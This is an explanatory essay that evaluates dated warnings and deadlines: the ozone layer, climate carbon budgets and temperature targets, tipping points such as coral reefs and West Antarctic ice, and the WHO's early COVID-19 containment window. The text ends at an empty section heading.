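The warning that continued CFC emissions would badly damage the ozone layer should be classed as "averted". People acted, and the evidence that harm would otherwise have followed doesn't come only from those who gave the warning. Aircraft measured the chemistry inside the hole, and satellites have detected the pattern expected from falling chlorine. Even if emissions had been held constant, the ozone loss would have been large. The evidence for a two-thirds loss by 2065 is weaker, because that projection assumes decades of steady growth in emissions, which concerned governments might not have allowed.

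It is harder to identify a deadline that anyone met, because sunlight constantly makes new ozone and the layer can recover from almost any loss once the chlorine has gone. In the single-gas example, if emissions had grown by 3 percent a year and stopped completely in 2007 instead of 1987, recovery would have come about 93 years later. Many more people would have developed skin cancer in the meantime, an irreversible harm, but stopping in 2007 would still have been far better than stopping in 2027. Governments would have had until some time in the 2040s to prevent even the tropical collapse, the nearest thing to a sudden threshold, allowing a few years for the gases to reach the stratosphere.

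Governments did permanently lose the chance to keep an Antarctic ozone hole from forming at all. The hole began to appear around 1980, so they would have had to end most CFC use within a few years of Molina and Rowland's paper. Nobody warned of that deadline before it passed. At the time, the academy was advising that a wait of up to two years would be reasonable, and nobody yet knew that clouds over Antarctica would make the chlorine so destructive.

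## Climate deadlines derived from temperature targets

Some deadlines follow from a chosen goal. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C above preindustrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Scientists can calculate how fast emissions must fall to stay within either limit, and how much harder each year of delay makes this.

### The carbon budget

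Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide (CO2) that people have ever emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming reaches the limit. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates in the summary of its latest annual Emissions Gap Report that five years of emissions at the current rate add about 200 billion tons of CO2 and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C (reprinted in Desdemona Despair, *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026).

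Let B be the budget and E the emissions in the first year. If emissions then fall by the same fraction r every year, the total over all future years is

E + E(1 − r) + E(1 − r)² + … = E/r.

Emissions stay within the budget if E/r is no larger than B, so the smallest sufficient yearly cut is r = E/B.

The 2022 *Summary for Policymakers* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, gave a budget of 500 billion tons of CO2 from the start of 2020 for even odds of keeping warming below 1.5°C. The newest estimate, in the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, is 150 billion tons.

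| Start of the cuts | Budget for even odds of 1.5°C (billion tons) | Emissions per year (billion tons) | Cut needed every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| 2025 | 130 | 42 | 32% |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 150 | 43.3 | 29% |

Even cutting emissions by 8 percent a year was a demanding target. Fossil-fuel emissions fell by about 5 percent in 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced road and air travel, and they rebounded the next year. Cuts of 32 percent a year would eliminate more than two-thirds of emissions within three years.

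The budget shrank by 370 billion tons between 2020 and 2025, but people emitted only about 200 billion tons in that time. The rest of the drop came from new estimates of how far the world had already warmed and of how other pollutants affect the temperature. Revisions can also enlarge the budget. People emitted about 42 billion tons in 2025, yet the budget at the start of 2026 was still 130 billion tons, because human-caused warming had risen less than expected (Climate Change Tracker, *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*, 2026).

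The Global Carbon Project published a budget of 170 billion tons for the same date, January 2026. With emissions of 43 billion tons a year, that budget requires a cut of 25 percent a year, while a budget of 130 billion tons requires 33 percent. In 2020, an extra 40 billion tons would have changed the required cut by less than one percentage point. As a budget runs out, the required cut grows so fast that small disagreements about the science change it greatly, although none of these cuts is remotely practical.

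The Global Carbon Project also gave budgets of 525 billion tons for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C, which require cuts of about 8 and 4 percent a year, respectively. The rate of cuts that would have given an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C if begun in 2020 now gives an even chance of holding it to 1.7°C.

### The turning point of 2020

In June 2017 *Nature* published "Three years to safeguard our climate", a comment by Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN's climate secretariat during the Paris negotiations, and five co-authors. They warned that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising or stayed level after 2020, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Three years to safeguard our climate* (2017). They were hopeful because CO2 emissions from fossil fuels had been flat for three years. They set milestones for 2020, such as getting 30 percent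 of the world's electricity from renewables and having electric vehicles make up 15 percent of new car sales.

One of the co-authors, Stefan Rahmstorf, had set out the arithmetic a few weeks earlier. *Why global emissions must peak by 2020* (Rahmstorf and Levermann 2017) put the emissions budget for the Paris limits between 150 and 1,050 billion tons and took 600 billion as the middle. With emissions of 39 billion tons a year, the formula gives a required cut of 6.5 percent a year from 2017, rising to 8 percent from 2020 and 13.5 percent from 2025 if emissions stay level. The required cut grows faster the longer emissions stay level, but it doesn't jump suddenly at 2020. Rahmstorf and Levermann chose that year because they thought a later peak would leave too little time to replace the world's energy system. Even a peak in 2020 left only about twenty years to reach zero emissions.

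Newspapers turned a warning about a target into a warning about the harm itself. The Guardian ran the headline *World has three years left to stop dangerous climate change, warn experts* (Harvey 2017). Another headline, in Carbon Brief's daily roundup, gave the world three years "to save humanity", although the summary beneath it correctly said that this was the time left to *start* making significant cuts. The scientists had helped create this impression. The Potsdam Institute's *Turning the Climate Tide by 2020* (2017) quoted Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, another co-author, saying the world "may be fatally wounded by negligence until 2020."

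The emissions plateau ended in 2017. That November, Future Earth and the Earth League's *The 10 Science ‘Must Knows’ on Climate Change* (2017) reported that fossil-fuel and industrial emissions were on course to grow by 2 percent. By January 2019, analysts at the World Resources Institute had concluded that the world would miss the 2020 turning point (Galey, *World to miss 2020 climate 'turning point'*, 2019). Emissions fell during the pandemic but rebounded, and total CO2 emissions are heading for a record 43.3 billion tons in 2026. The world reached the milestones for renewable electricity and electric cars about three years late.

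The claim about 2020 covered two temperature limits, which need separate ratings. It roughly held for 1.5°C, since the required cut went from very difficult in 2020 to hopeless in 2025. The window for 2°C did not close. UNEP's newest 2°C scenario has a two-in-three chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C, and it requires emissions to fall by 24 percent between 2025 and 2035, or about 2.7 percent a year. Such cuts would be a great change from the past decade, but they are far from "almost unattainable". If governments fail to make them, the rating for 2°C could still become "misdated".

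### The "12 years" of 2018

The next deadline came from a special report on 1.5°C that governments had requested in Paris. The IPCC (2018) examined computer scenarios with "no or limited overshoot", in which warming either stays below 1.5°C or exceeds it by less than a tenth of a degree before falling back. In those scenarios, CO2 emissions "decline by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030" and reach net zero around 2050. The report also estimated that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate.

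One statement describes how far emissions have to fall by 2030, and the other gives 2030 as the earliest likely date for reaching 1.5°C. Newspapers and campaigners merged the two into the message that the world had 12 years to prevent a catastrophe. Pearce and Lindemer, in *Communications*, use this as a case study of how a paragraph in a scientific report can become a political slogan.

Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist who had helped lead the IPCC report's opening chapter, supported the students striking from school over climate change but disliked the "12 years" slogan. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, an essay for the Oxford Martin School, Allen (2019) asked them to "please stop saying something globally bad is going to happen in 2030." Bad things were already happening, he wrote, and every half a degree mattered, but the IPCC had not found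 a boundary at 1.5°C beyond which disaster would follow. He also objected to the idea that people had 12 years to act, because emissions have to start falling at once if they are to fall by nearly half before 2030.

Total CO2 emissions grew by an average of 0.3 percent a year between 2016 and 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). That was much slower than the 1.7 percent a year of the decade before, but emissions would now have to fall by about half in four years to be 45 percent below their 2010 level by 2030.

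Twelve years looks about right as a forecast of when warming would reach 1.5°C, although it was the low end of the IPCC's range. Anyone who took the slogan to mean that action could wait until 2029 was wrong by several years, because the chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C without a larger overshoot had gone by 2026.

### A peak "before 2025"

In April 2022 the IPCC described a newer set of scenarios. In those with a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot, greenhouse gas emissions peaked "between 2020 and at the latest before 2025". Emissions peaked in the same period in scenarios that kept warming below 2°C and assumed immediate action.

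Many news reports took the IPCC's phrase "before 2025" to mean that emissions could go on rising until 2025. But the modelers had mostly calculated emissions at five-year intervals, so the phrase meant that emissions were already falling by 2025, the first date they calculated after 2020. Other coverage, including Dialogue Earth's, used the phrase "now or never" from Jim Skea, a leader of the IPCC's work on cutting emissions. He had applied it only to the 1.5°C limit.

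The IPCC's statement was also weaker than a deadline. It described what happened in scenarios that met the target, and for 2°C it covered only those in which governments acted immediately. It doesn't show that limiting warming to 2°C is impossible if emissions peak later.

UNEP puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tons, counting other gases by their warming effect. That is 0.1 billion less than in 2024, a difference much too small to be sure of. If the decline proved permanent, emissions would have peaked in 2024, which meets the "before 2025" deadline. That would hardly matter, because the scenarios also required emissions to be 43 percent below their 2019 level by 2030. Warming depends on total emissions over time, so the year of the peak makes little difference unless emissions then fall quickly.

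The claim held for 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot. UNEP concluded in October 2026 that this opportunity "has been lost". This conclusion depends on the same kind of models that produced the deadline, including modelers' judgment of how quickly countries can change. Still, when the carbon budget equals about three and a half years of emissions, the target is out of reach even under more optimistic assumptions about speed.

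### Stiell's "two years"

In April 2024 Simon Stiell, the head of the UN's climate secretariat, gave a speech in London titled "Two years to save the world". He admitted that the title might sound melodramatic, but said the next two years were "essential in saving our planet".

He based his claim on the calendar of negotiations. Governments were due to agree on new money for poorer countries in late 2024 and to submit new national climate plans in 2025. His claim was therefore about a policy window, but the headlines presented it as one about the survival of the world.

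About two-thirds of countries had submitted new plans by the time of UNEP's 2026 report. If they carry out these plans in full, emissions in 2035 will be 11 to 15 percent lower than in 2025, about half the cut in UNEP's 2°C scenario. Emissions hardly changed in 2025, and the small fall in fossil-fuel emissions expected for 2026 is largely due to the conflict with Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and reduced oil use.

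Stiell's two years ended in April 2026. He never defined "save the world", so nobody can judge whether it happened. The narrower hope for strong new climate plans was mostly disappointed, but governments can still strengthen their plans at any time, and the next regular round is due around 2030.

### Where 1.5°C stands now

The average temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5°C above the preindustrial level. Scientists judge the Paris limit by averages over decades, so one year above 1.5°C didn't breach it. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, and unusually warm water in the North Atlantic added to the heat that year. Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* put human-caused warming at 1.36°C. In 2025 the observed temperature fell to 1.39°C above the preindustrial level, but human-caused warming rose to 1.38°C, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Progress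 of Global Climate Change 2025*. Human-caused warming is increasing by about 0.27°C per decade, which would take it past 1.5°C around 2030. Another strong El Niño developed in 2026, so single years may again be well above the trend.

In November 2025, UNEP's *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* still described exceeding 1.5°C within a decade as likely. In a September 2026 report on overshoot, UNEP called staying below 1.5°C impossible for the first time, according to Eos. UNEP's new plan is to limit how far and for how long temperatures exceed that limit, and then to bring them back down.

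In the most ambitious scenario that UNEP considers feasible, there is a two-in-three chance that warming peaks at no more than 1.7 to 1.8°C, and about an even chance that it returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions have to fall faster than in any current plan:

| Year | Cut in the lowest-overshoot scenario, compared with 2025 | Cut if countries fully carry out their new plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
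| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |
| 2040 | 69% | No figure |

Emissions cuts can stop the warming, but reversing it to this extent also requires removing about 320 billion tons of CO2 from the air by 2100, an average of more than 4 billion tons a year, and storing it permanently. New forests now absorb about 2 billion tons a year, while permanent deforestation releases nearly 4 billion. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, remove less in a year than the roughly 2 million tons the world's fossil fuels release in 30 minutes. UNEP says it is uncertain whether removal can grow this much.

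Some damage from overshooting 1.5°C would remain even if temperatures later returned to that level. A higher peak and a longer overshoot raise the risk of permanent losses, for example of ice sheets and coral reefs, so two paths that both end at 1.5°C in 2100 can lead to very different outcomes.

### Whether anything ends at 1.5°C

Al-Monitor reported that UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, says 1.5°C "is still the goal" but that the world must now approach it "from above". Critics answer that a missed target should count as missed. The Tyndall Centre's *The overshoot myth* introduces an article in which Robert Watson, a former IPCC chair, argues that people can't keep burning fossil fuels and expect future scientists to bring the temperature back to 1.5°C. The research institute Climate Analytics complained in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* that UNEP's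 September report barely mentioned phasing out fossil fuels (Climate Analytics 2026).

UNEP's figures illustrate the worry about moving the goal. UNEP measures the "emissions gap" between what countries have pledged and what a target requires. The gap for 2035 is 25 billion tons when measured against the previous year's 1.5°C scenario, which assumed that cuts began in 2020. It is 16 billion tons against the new scenario, which starts in 2025 and allows more overshoot. The pledges are the same in both calculations, so the gap shrinks by more than a third without any extra effort by countries. UNEP published both numbers, but a reader who sees only the new one could easily mistake the smaller gap for progress.

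Other scientists think the number gets too much attention. In *Why 1.5° C Matters*, Allen (2023) argued that every tenth of a degree matters and that passing 1.5°C doesn't set off unstoppable chaos, though each year of delay adds to the cleanup that later generations will have to pay for. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist commenting on UNEP's October report, wrote that decades of inadequate action had closed off some opportunities but that ambitious action could still prevent much greater harm. The relationship between emissions and warming supports them. Five more years of current emissions add about 0.1°C whether the world is at 1.3°C or 1.6°C, and if each extra tenth does more damage than the last, cutting emissions becomes more valuable after the world misses the target.

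One side is mostly asking whether governments kept a promise, and the other whether cutting emissions is still worthwhile. The first question has a yes-or-no answer, and people in low-lying countries who had relied on the 1.5°C limit have good reason to want that answer on the record. The second depends on the harm the next ton causes, which doesn't change abruptly at the limit. Allen has defended both positions. At the 2021 Glasgow climate summit, a draft of the final decision included the goal of limiting warming "to 1.5 °C by 2100". Allen (2021), in *“1.5 °C by 2100” in the draft decision text*, objected to the claim, which delegates had heard, that the IPCC's 2018 report supported this wording. Adding "by 2100" would allow any amount of warming in the meantime, provided temperatures came back down in time.

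A goal of this kind also can't fail until 2100, when everyone who set it will have left office. UNEP's scenario is easier to test because it includes nearer dates. Its first assumption is that stringent cuts start in 2025, but CO2 emissions are on course for a record in 2026. UNEP warns that without those cuts this path will also become unachievable. If emissions don't start falling soon, UNEP will have to replace the scenario with one that peaks higher, and the deadline for 1.5°C will be renewed again.

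## Dated warnings of climate catastrophe and physical tipping points

Many public warnings go beyond missed temperature targets and give a date for catastrophe, or for the last chance to prevent it. They often mention "tipping points", which some physical systems do have, but most public countdowns have had little basis in measured thresholds.

### Seventy-nine predictions

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) examined 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the catastrophe. The average time to the predicted catastrophe was 22 years for the 11 predictions made before 2000 and 21 years for the 68 made later.

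*The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), by Rode and Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University, found that about 43 percent of the predictions of climate catastrophe it examined mentioned no uncertainty. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 percent of their predictions, and other people did so in less than half of theirs. Predictions that mentioned no uncertainty also had more online search results. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may prefer confident speakers, which would favor non-scientists even without any bias against science. But famous speakers also get more search results, and the counts can't separate the effect of fame from that of confidence.

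Some scientists have also been overconfident. In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), the NASA climate modeler Gavin Schmidt recalls two researchers who predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s by extending a curve without a physical basis for doing so.

Fischbeck said that all 48 expired forecasts were wrong. Predictions of a literal apocalypse could only be recorded as failures, because nobody would have survived to record a success. These failures are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of climate forecasts in general. A collection of more modest predictions, such as hotter summers, would have included many successes.

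A more serious problem is that some of the predictions were conditional. Prince Charles, now king, repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act. If the date in such a warning is the deadline for action, the absence of a collapse just after that date does not show that the warning was wrong, because the warning did not say when the collapse would happen. It is still fair to criticize Charles for replacing expired dates with new ones, since someone who moves a deadline should explain what was wrong with the first.

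### The UN official's ten years

In June 1989, the Associated Press article *U.N. Predicts Disaster if Global Warming Not Checked* reported a warning from Noel Brown, who directed the New York office of the UN Environment Programme. Brown said rising seas could wipe out entire nations if the warming trend was "not reversed by the year 2000". People who collect failed predictions often quote this as a forecast that countries would be under water by 2000.

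That is a misreading, as Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019) explains. The year 2000 was the deadline for reversing the trend, and the studies behind the story made projections for much later dates. The story also made Brown's deadline sound stricter than his own words did. It said governments had ten years before the problem went "beyond human control", but quoted Brown as saying only that within ten years "we have an opportunity to start the stabilizing process". Snopes found no UN report that contained the ten-year window.

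Brown also said that temperatures would rise by 1 to 7 degrees Fahrenheit in 30 years. They rose by about 1 degree, the bottom of a range so wide that the forecast was unlikely to be wrong.

Governments failed to reverse the warming trend by 2000, but warming did not then go "beyond human control", because how much more occurred still depended on what they did afterwards. The warning about drowned nations can't be scored, because it included no date for the flooding and the sea may still rise three feet.

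### Hansen's ten years

James Hansen, who then ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, said several times in 2006 that the world had about ten years to act. In *The Threat to the Planet* (Hansen 2006), a speech that November, he said people had to start moving energy systems "in a fundamentally different direction within about a decade". He warned that otherwise it would become impossible to avoid losing a large fraction of the world's species and, eventually, major ice sheets.

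Schmidt explained in *Runaway tipping points of no return* (2006) that Hansen's ten-year deadline came from inertia. Power stations run for decades, and the oceans warm so slowly that about another half a degree of warming was already on its way. Hansen's "alternative scenario" would limit further warming to less than 1°C, which required CO2 emissions to fall by about 25 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100. Another decade of business as usual would make this scenario unachievable, but Hansen did not expect anything to collapse in 2016.

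The science writer David Appell asked in *ten years* (2006) what exactly "tips" in ten years. He argued that emissions, melting and sea level all change gradually, so people must have made the number up for political reasons. A reader replied that a deadline doesn't require a sudden change. If the world must stay below some temperature, and temperatures lag emissions by decades, then there is a last date to act even if everything changes gradually. The reply is correct, but such a date is only as reliable as the estimates of which temperature is dangerous and how fast people can cut emissions.

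Emissions then kept growing for a decade at close to the business-as-usual rate. The claim held for Hansen's own scenario, since a 25 percent cut by 2050 would now take the world well past his limit of roughly 1.8°C above the preindustrial level. But the window for staying below that temperature did not close in 2016. The world could still do so under UNEP's lowest-overshoot scenario, which requires a 45 percent cut in emissions by 2035 instead of Hansen's 25 percent by 2050. Some of that difference comes from newer science, but much of it comes from the delay. It is too early to judge the parts of the claim about species and ice sheets.

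Hansen also renewed the deadline in January 2011. According to Carbon Brief's *Hansen* (2011), he called his choice of a decade "prescient" but added that calamities would be unavoidable if emissions kept rising for the next ten years.

### The hundred months

On August 1, 2008, the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, started an online clock that counted down 100 months. According to the foundation's *One Hundred Months* (2008), the world could be past "the point of no return" when the clock stopped.

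The campaigners had taken their threshold from a 2006 analysis by the climate scientist Malte Meinshausen, who estimated the risk of exceeding 2°C at different concentrations of greenhouse gases. At 400 parts per million, with other influences converted to an equivalent amount of CO2, the world was still "likely" (a chance of at least 66 percent) to stay below 2°C. The campaigners calculated that the air would reach that concentration in December 2016.

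| Stable concentration (parts per million) | Risk of eventually exceeding 2°C |
|---|---|
| 400 | 2–57% |
| 450 | 26–78% |
| 550 | 68–99% |

These figures come from an article by the environmental writer Mark Lynas, which Common Dreams (2008) republished. Lynas pointed out that the risk rises steadily and that nothing special happens at 400. Even then, the 2°C of warming would not arrive before the end of the century.

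The starting concentration was also uncertain. The IPCC's 2007 assessment put the 2005 level at about 455 parts per million for long-lived greenhouse gases alone, and at about 375 after allowing for pollutants that cool the planet. By the first measure, the concentration had passed 400 before the countdown began. According to Carbon Brief's *Can we estimate the tipping point into irreversible climate change?* (2012), Joe Smith of the Open University had signed a letter for the campaign. Halfway through the countdown, he told Carbon Brief that he did not think science could put a date on a critical threshold.

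This window did not close. Ten years after the clock stopped, UNEP's 2°C scenario still meets the campaign's own definition of "likely".

### The case against deadlines

The geographer Mike Hulme marked the end of the 100 months with an essay, *Deadline-ism* (Hulme 2016). He argued that nobody knows the future well enough to set such countdowns, and that they make people feel helpless or cynical. In his view it is never too late for useful action, and people should act out of care and duty. In a 2015 comment in *Nature*, the German climate policy researcher Oliver Geden argued that scientific advisers had kept the 2°C goal looking feasible by changing their assumptions whenever governments failed to cut emissions, mainly by assuming more carbon removal later.

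Hulme and Geden then wrote *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* with three other researchers (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019). A climate clock shows how long the carbon budget will last at current emissions. Governments can slow the clock by cutting emissions, but they can also gain time by redefining the budget to allow a temporary overshoot. Or they could reflect sunlight to hold the temperature down while CO2 kept building up. Only large-scale carbon removal could then make up for the delay. Asayama and colleagues also feared that governments would use talk of an emergency to justify authoritarian rule, and that people would stop believing climate scientists when the predicted disaster did not come.

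Part of this has happened, since UNEP now plans for an overshoot of 1.5°C. But it is hard to blame the countdowns, because governments would probably have missed that limit without them.

Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, agreed that the world won't end in 2030 but defended having a deadline about a decade away. Cars stay on the road for many years and power plants last longer, so replacing them takes time. Ten or twelve years is long enough to make large changes and short enough to hold people's attention. These are good reasons to set a deadline for a particular piece of work, but they don't justify telling people that everything is lost once it passes.

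### Whether deadlines motivate people

Lynas predicted that when the 100 months ran out, some people would give up and others would decide the danger had never been real. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction.

Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to read an article that gave the 12-year deadline, an article that refuted it, or nothing. Wells (2021), in *Deadlines may be effective in building support for climate change action*, reports that the deadline article made people see climate change as more severe and raised support for political action, compared with reading nothing. Its readers also felt more able to do something about the problem, so there was no sign of despair. The refutation also made readers feel more able to act, but did not clearly raise their support for political action. The reported results compare each article only with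 no article, so they don't prove that the deadline was more persuasive than the refutation. The deadline was still about a decade away, so the experiment can't show how people react when one passes.

In *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support*, Rinscheid and Fesenfeld (2021) ran experiments with 9,911 eligible voters in Germany and the United States. Stressing urgency was not enough to win more support for climate policies. It is easier to agree that a problem deserves attention than to accept a specific policy and its costs.

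The best evidence on whether false alarms reduce trust comes from weather warnings. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people used forecasts to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Those who got many false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often, while forecasts that included a probability led to better decisions. These findings may not apply to climate deadlines, because people who salt roads learn by morning whether a warning was right, and nobody gets such quick feedback on a climate deadline. Rode and Fischbeck's concern that failed predictions damage trust in climate science is reasonable, but they studied the predictions, not how listeners reacted to them.

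### What a tipping point is

Hulme is right that it is never too late to limit warming, but particular parts of the natural world can still disappear permanently.

Warming often causes changes that produce more warming. Melting sea ice, for example, uncovers dark water that absorbs more sunlight. Suppose that an initial warming D causes a further warming of rD, which causes another r²D, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

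D + rD + r²D + … = D / (1 − r).

With r = 0.5, warming reaches twice its original amount and then stops. Schmidt used this sum to explain why a feedback need not cause runaway warming. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which the feedbacks in part of the climate system are strong enough to sustain a change even if the outside pressure stops growing. The change then continues until the system settles into a different state.

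Reversing a change past a tipping point may require more cooling than the warming that caused it, which scientists call hysteresis. The top of the Greenland ice sheet, for example, is cold partly because it is high. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, so a lost ice sheet would probably not grow back. Schmidt thought Arctic summer sea ice, by contrast, could return within a decade or so if the planet cooled, so crossing a tipping point is not always irreversible.

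### Coral reefs and the West Antarctic ice sheet

Warm-water corals get most of their food from algae that live inside them. When the water is too hot, the corals expel the algae and turn white, and if the heat lasts, they starve. Seaweed can then cover the dead reef and keep young corals from settling, and fewer adults are left to produce young. The reef may therefore not recover even if the water cools to its earlier temperature.

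In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that warm-water coral reefs would die off widely at 1.5°C of global warming, with a range of 1 to 2°C. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* lowered the estimate to 1.2°C, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. Human-caused warming reached 1.38°C in 2025, so the world has already passed the threshold by the newer central estimate. Some reef scientists disagree. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland thinks corals may adapt and some reefs could survive 2°C. The estimate is also a single global figure for thousands of reefs that fail at different temperatures.

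The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea levels by more than three meters. Much of it rests on ground that is below sea level and slopes downward inland. Warm seawater melts the ice where it begins to float, and the edge retreats onto deeper ground, where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows into the sea faster, which can drive the edge back further.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold for collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet at 1.5°C, with a range of 1 to 3°C, and estimated that the collapse would take at least 500 years. In 2020, Julius Garbe and colleagues slowly warmed and then cooled a model of Antarctica to study the ice sheet's hysteresis. At about 2°C above the preindustrial level, partial collapse of the West Antarctic ice became inevitable in the model. The ice did not regain its present size until the temperature was at least 1°C below the preindustrial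 level, about 3°C cooler than when collapse became inevitable.

### Why the window can close unnoticed

At the current rate of 0.27°C per decade, warming from 1 to 3°C takes about 74 years. If the ice sheet's threshold lies in that range, the world could cross it at any time from the early 2010s to the 2080s. Even perfect temperature measurements would not show when, because the threshold itself is uncertain.

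Observing the ice may not show whether a window has closed, either. In 2023 Ronja Reese and colleagues simulated what would happen if the climate stayed as it is today. Thwaites Glacier, one of the largest in West Antarctica, eventually collapsed in every version of their model, but the irreversible retreat began 300 to 500 years from now at the earliest. Until then, enough cooling might still save the glacier. But if nobody ever manages to cool the planet, the practical chance to save Thwaites ended when the world first became this warm, and no measurement at the time could have confirmed that.

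A system near a tipping point tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, so scientists have looked for this slowing as an early sign. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used this method to predict that the Atlantic currents that carry heat northward would collapse between 2025 and 2095. A year later, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues showed that equally reasonable choices of data and assumptions gave dates from 2050 to 8065.

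Because nobody knows where the threshold is, the chance of staying below it falls gradually even if the threshold is sharp. Suppose, for simplicity, that the West Antarctic threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3°C of warming. At 1.38°C, the chance that the world has passed it is already 19 percent, and each further decade of warming at the current rate adds 13 or 14 percentage points. Governments would add about as much risk by waiting through the 2030s as by waiting through the 2040s, and nobody is likely to notice if the world passes the threshold in either decade.

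## Epidemics and pandemic preparedness

In an epidemic, a chance to act can disappear within days, because each infected person can infect several others. Governments' interest in preparing for the next epidemic fades more slowly, over the months and years after the last one.

### What a week costs

If infections double every d days, their number after t days is

I(t) = I(0) × 2^(t/d).

If infections double every three days, they grow by a factor of 2^(7/3), or about 5, in one week and 2^(14/3), or about 25, in two weeks.

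How much this matters depends on what officials are trying to do. Containment means stopping the spread, usually by isolating infected people and tracing everyone they met. Suppose a city's staff can trace the contacts of up to 200 newly infected people a day, and 25 people caught the disease today. If daily infections double every three days, they reach that limit in nine days. After that, the staff miss more contacts every day, and those contacts infect others whom nobody is looking for. The city therefore has a hard deadline, because the chance of containment stays high for about nine days and then drops sharply. Hiring more people barely moves the deadline, since doubling the staff would add only three days and having ten times as many would add ten.

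The city's infection counts are also out of date. If an infected person takes ten days to fall ill, get tested and appear in the statistics, daily infections will have grown tenfold by then, so officials would see a report of 20 a day when the true number was 200.

Mitigation means slowing a disease that officials no longer expect to stop, so that hospitals can cope and fewer people catch it before there is a vaccine. If infections double every three days, each day of delay raises their number by 26 percent. Mitigation therefore becomes less effective the later it starts, but it has no fixed deadline, because it still protects people who haven't caught the disease.

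Acting earlier isn't always better when people can keep up a measure only briefly. A short lockdown imposed when almost nobody is immune mostly postpones the epidemic. Waiting can also have option value, meaning it keeps a choice open until people know more. But *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* points out that an epidemic growing as fast as Covid-19 did in early 2020 leaves effectively no time to learn before deciding.

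### The WHO's narrowing window

On February 4, 2020, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, said that China's measures against the new coronavirus had given the world a "window of opportunity" to halt it. Countries outside China had reported only 176 cases, according to *World has 'window of opportunity' to halt virus spread* (Larson, 2020).

On February 21, after new cases in Iran and Lebanon, Tedros said that the window was "still there" but "narrowing", and complained that governments were not providing the money the WHO had asked for (WHO, 2020). China Daily's *World must act fast to contain coronavirus, says WHO's Tedros* (2020) quotes him more fully, calling for action "before it closes completely". Three days later, UNOG Newsroom's *Press Conference* reported 2,074 cases outside China, and the WHO still thought containment was possible.

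By February 27, 2020, the count was 3,474 COVID-19 cases in 44 countries. Brazil, Georgia, Greece, North Macedonia, Norway, Pakistan and Romania had just reported their first cases. "This is your window of opportunity," Tedros told these seven countries in the *World Health Organization Opening Statement on COVID-19* (Ghebreyesus 2020), adding that they could contain the virus if they acted aggressively.

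On March 11, when Tedros first called the outbreak a pandemic, cases outside China had grown 13-fold in two weeks, according to the WHO's remarks of that day (2020). At that rate, cases doubled every 3.8 days, whereas reported cases doubled about every 5.6 days between February 4 and 24. But countries were also testing more people by March, so the virus itself may not have been spreading faster.

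For the world as a whole, the window had probably closed before Tedros said it was narrowing. Italian epidemiologists later found that the virus had already reached most towns in southern Lombardy by the time doctors identified the first local patient near Milan, on about February 20. Iran had reported 18 cases and four deaths in two days. Because the disease kills about one patient in a hundred, four deaths implied that hundreds of other cases had gone uncounted.

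Tedros also cited eight countries that had gone more than two weeks without reporting a case as evidence that early measures worked. They included India and Belgium, and Belgium ended the year with one of the highest reported death rates in the world. He did warn that those countries could see new cases, as Finland and Sweden just had. But a country that tests few people will report few cases even if the virus is spreading.

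Individual countries had more time. New Zealand reported its first case on February 28, closed its border in March, locked down a week later, and had stopped local transmission by June. None of the seven countries that Tedros addressed managed this. Most of them have long land borders, so New Zealand's example doesn't prove that they could have. The WHO was also advising against travel restrictions at the time, and closing the border was central to New Zealand's success. Tedros's advice to the seven countries can't be scored because he urged them to act "aggressively" and "now" without specifying an action or a date.

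In China, the deadline for containing COVID-19 depended on the strength of the measures used. Contact tracing had failed in Wuhan by January 2020, but a severe lockdown reduced infections to a level where tracing worked again. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* gives China's official count for all of 2020 as only 96,972 cases and 4,791 deaths. Confining people to their homes extended the early-2020 deadline for containment by tracing, but most governments would not impose such severe restrictions.

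### What earlier action would have changed

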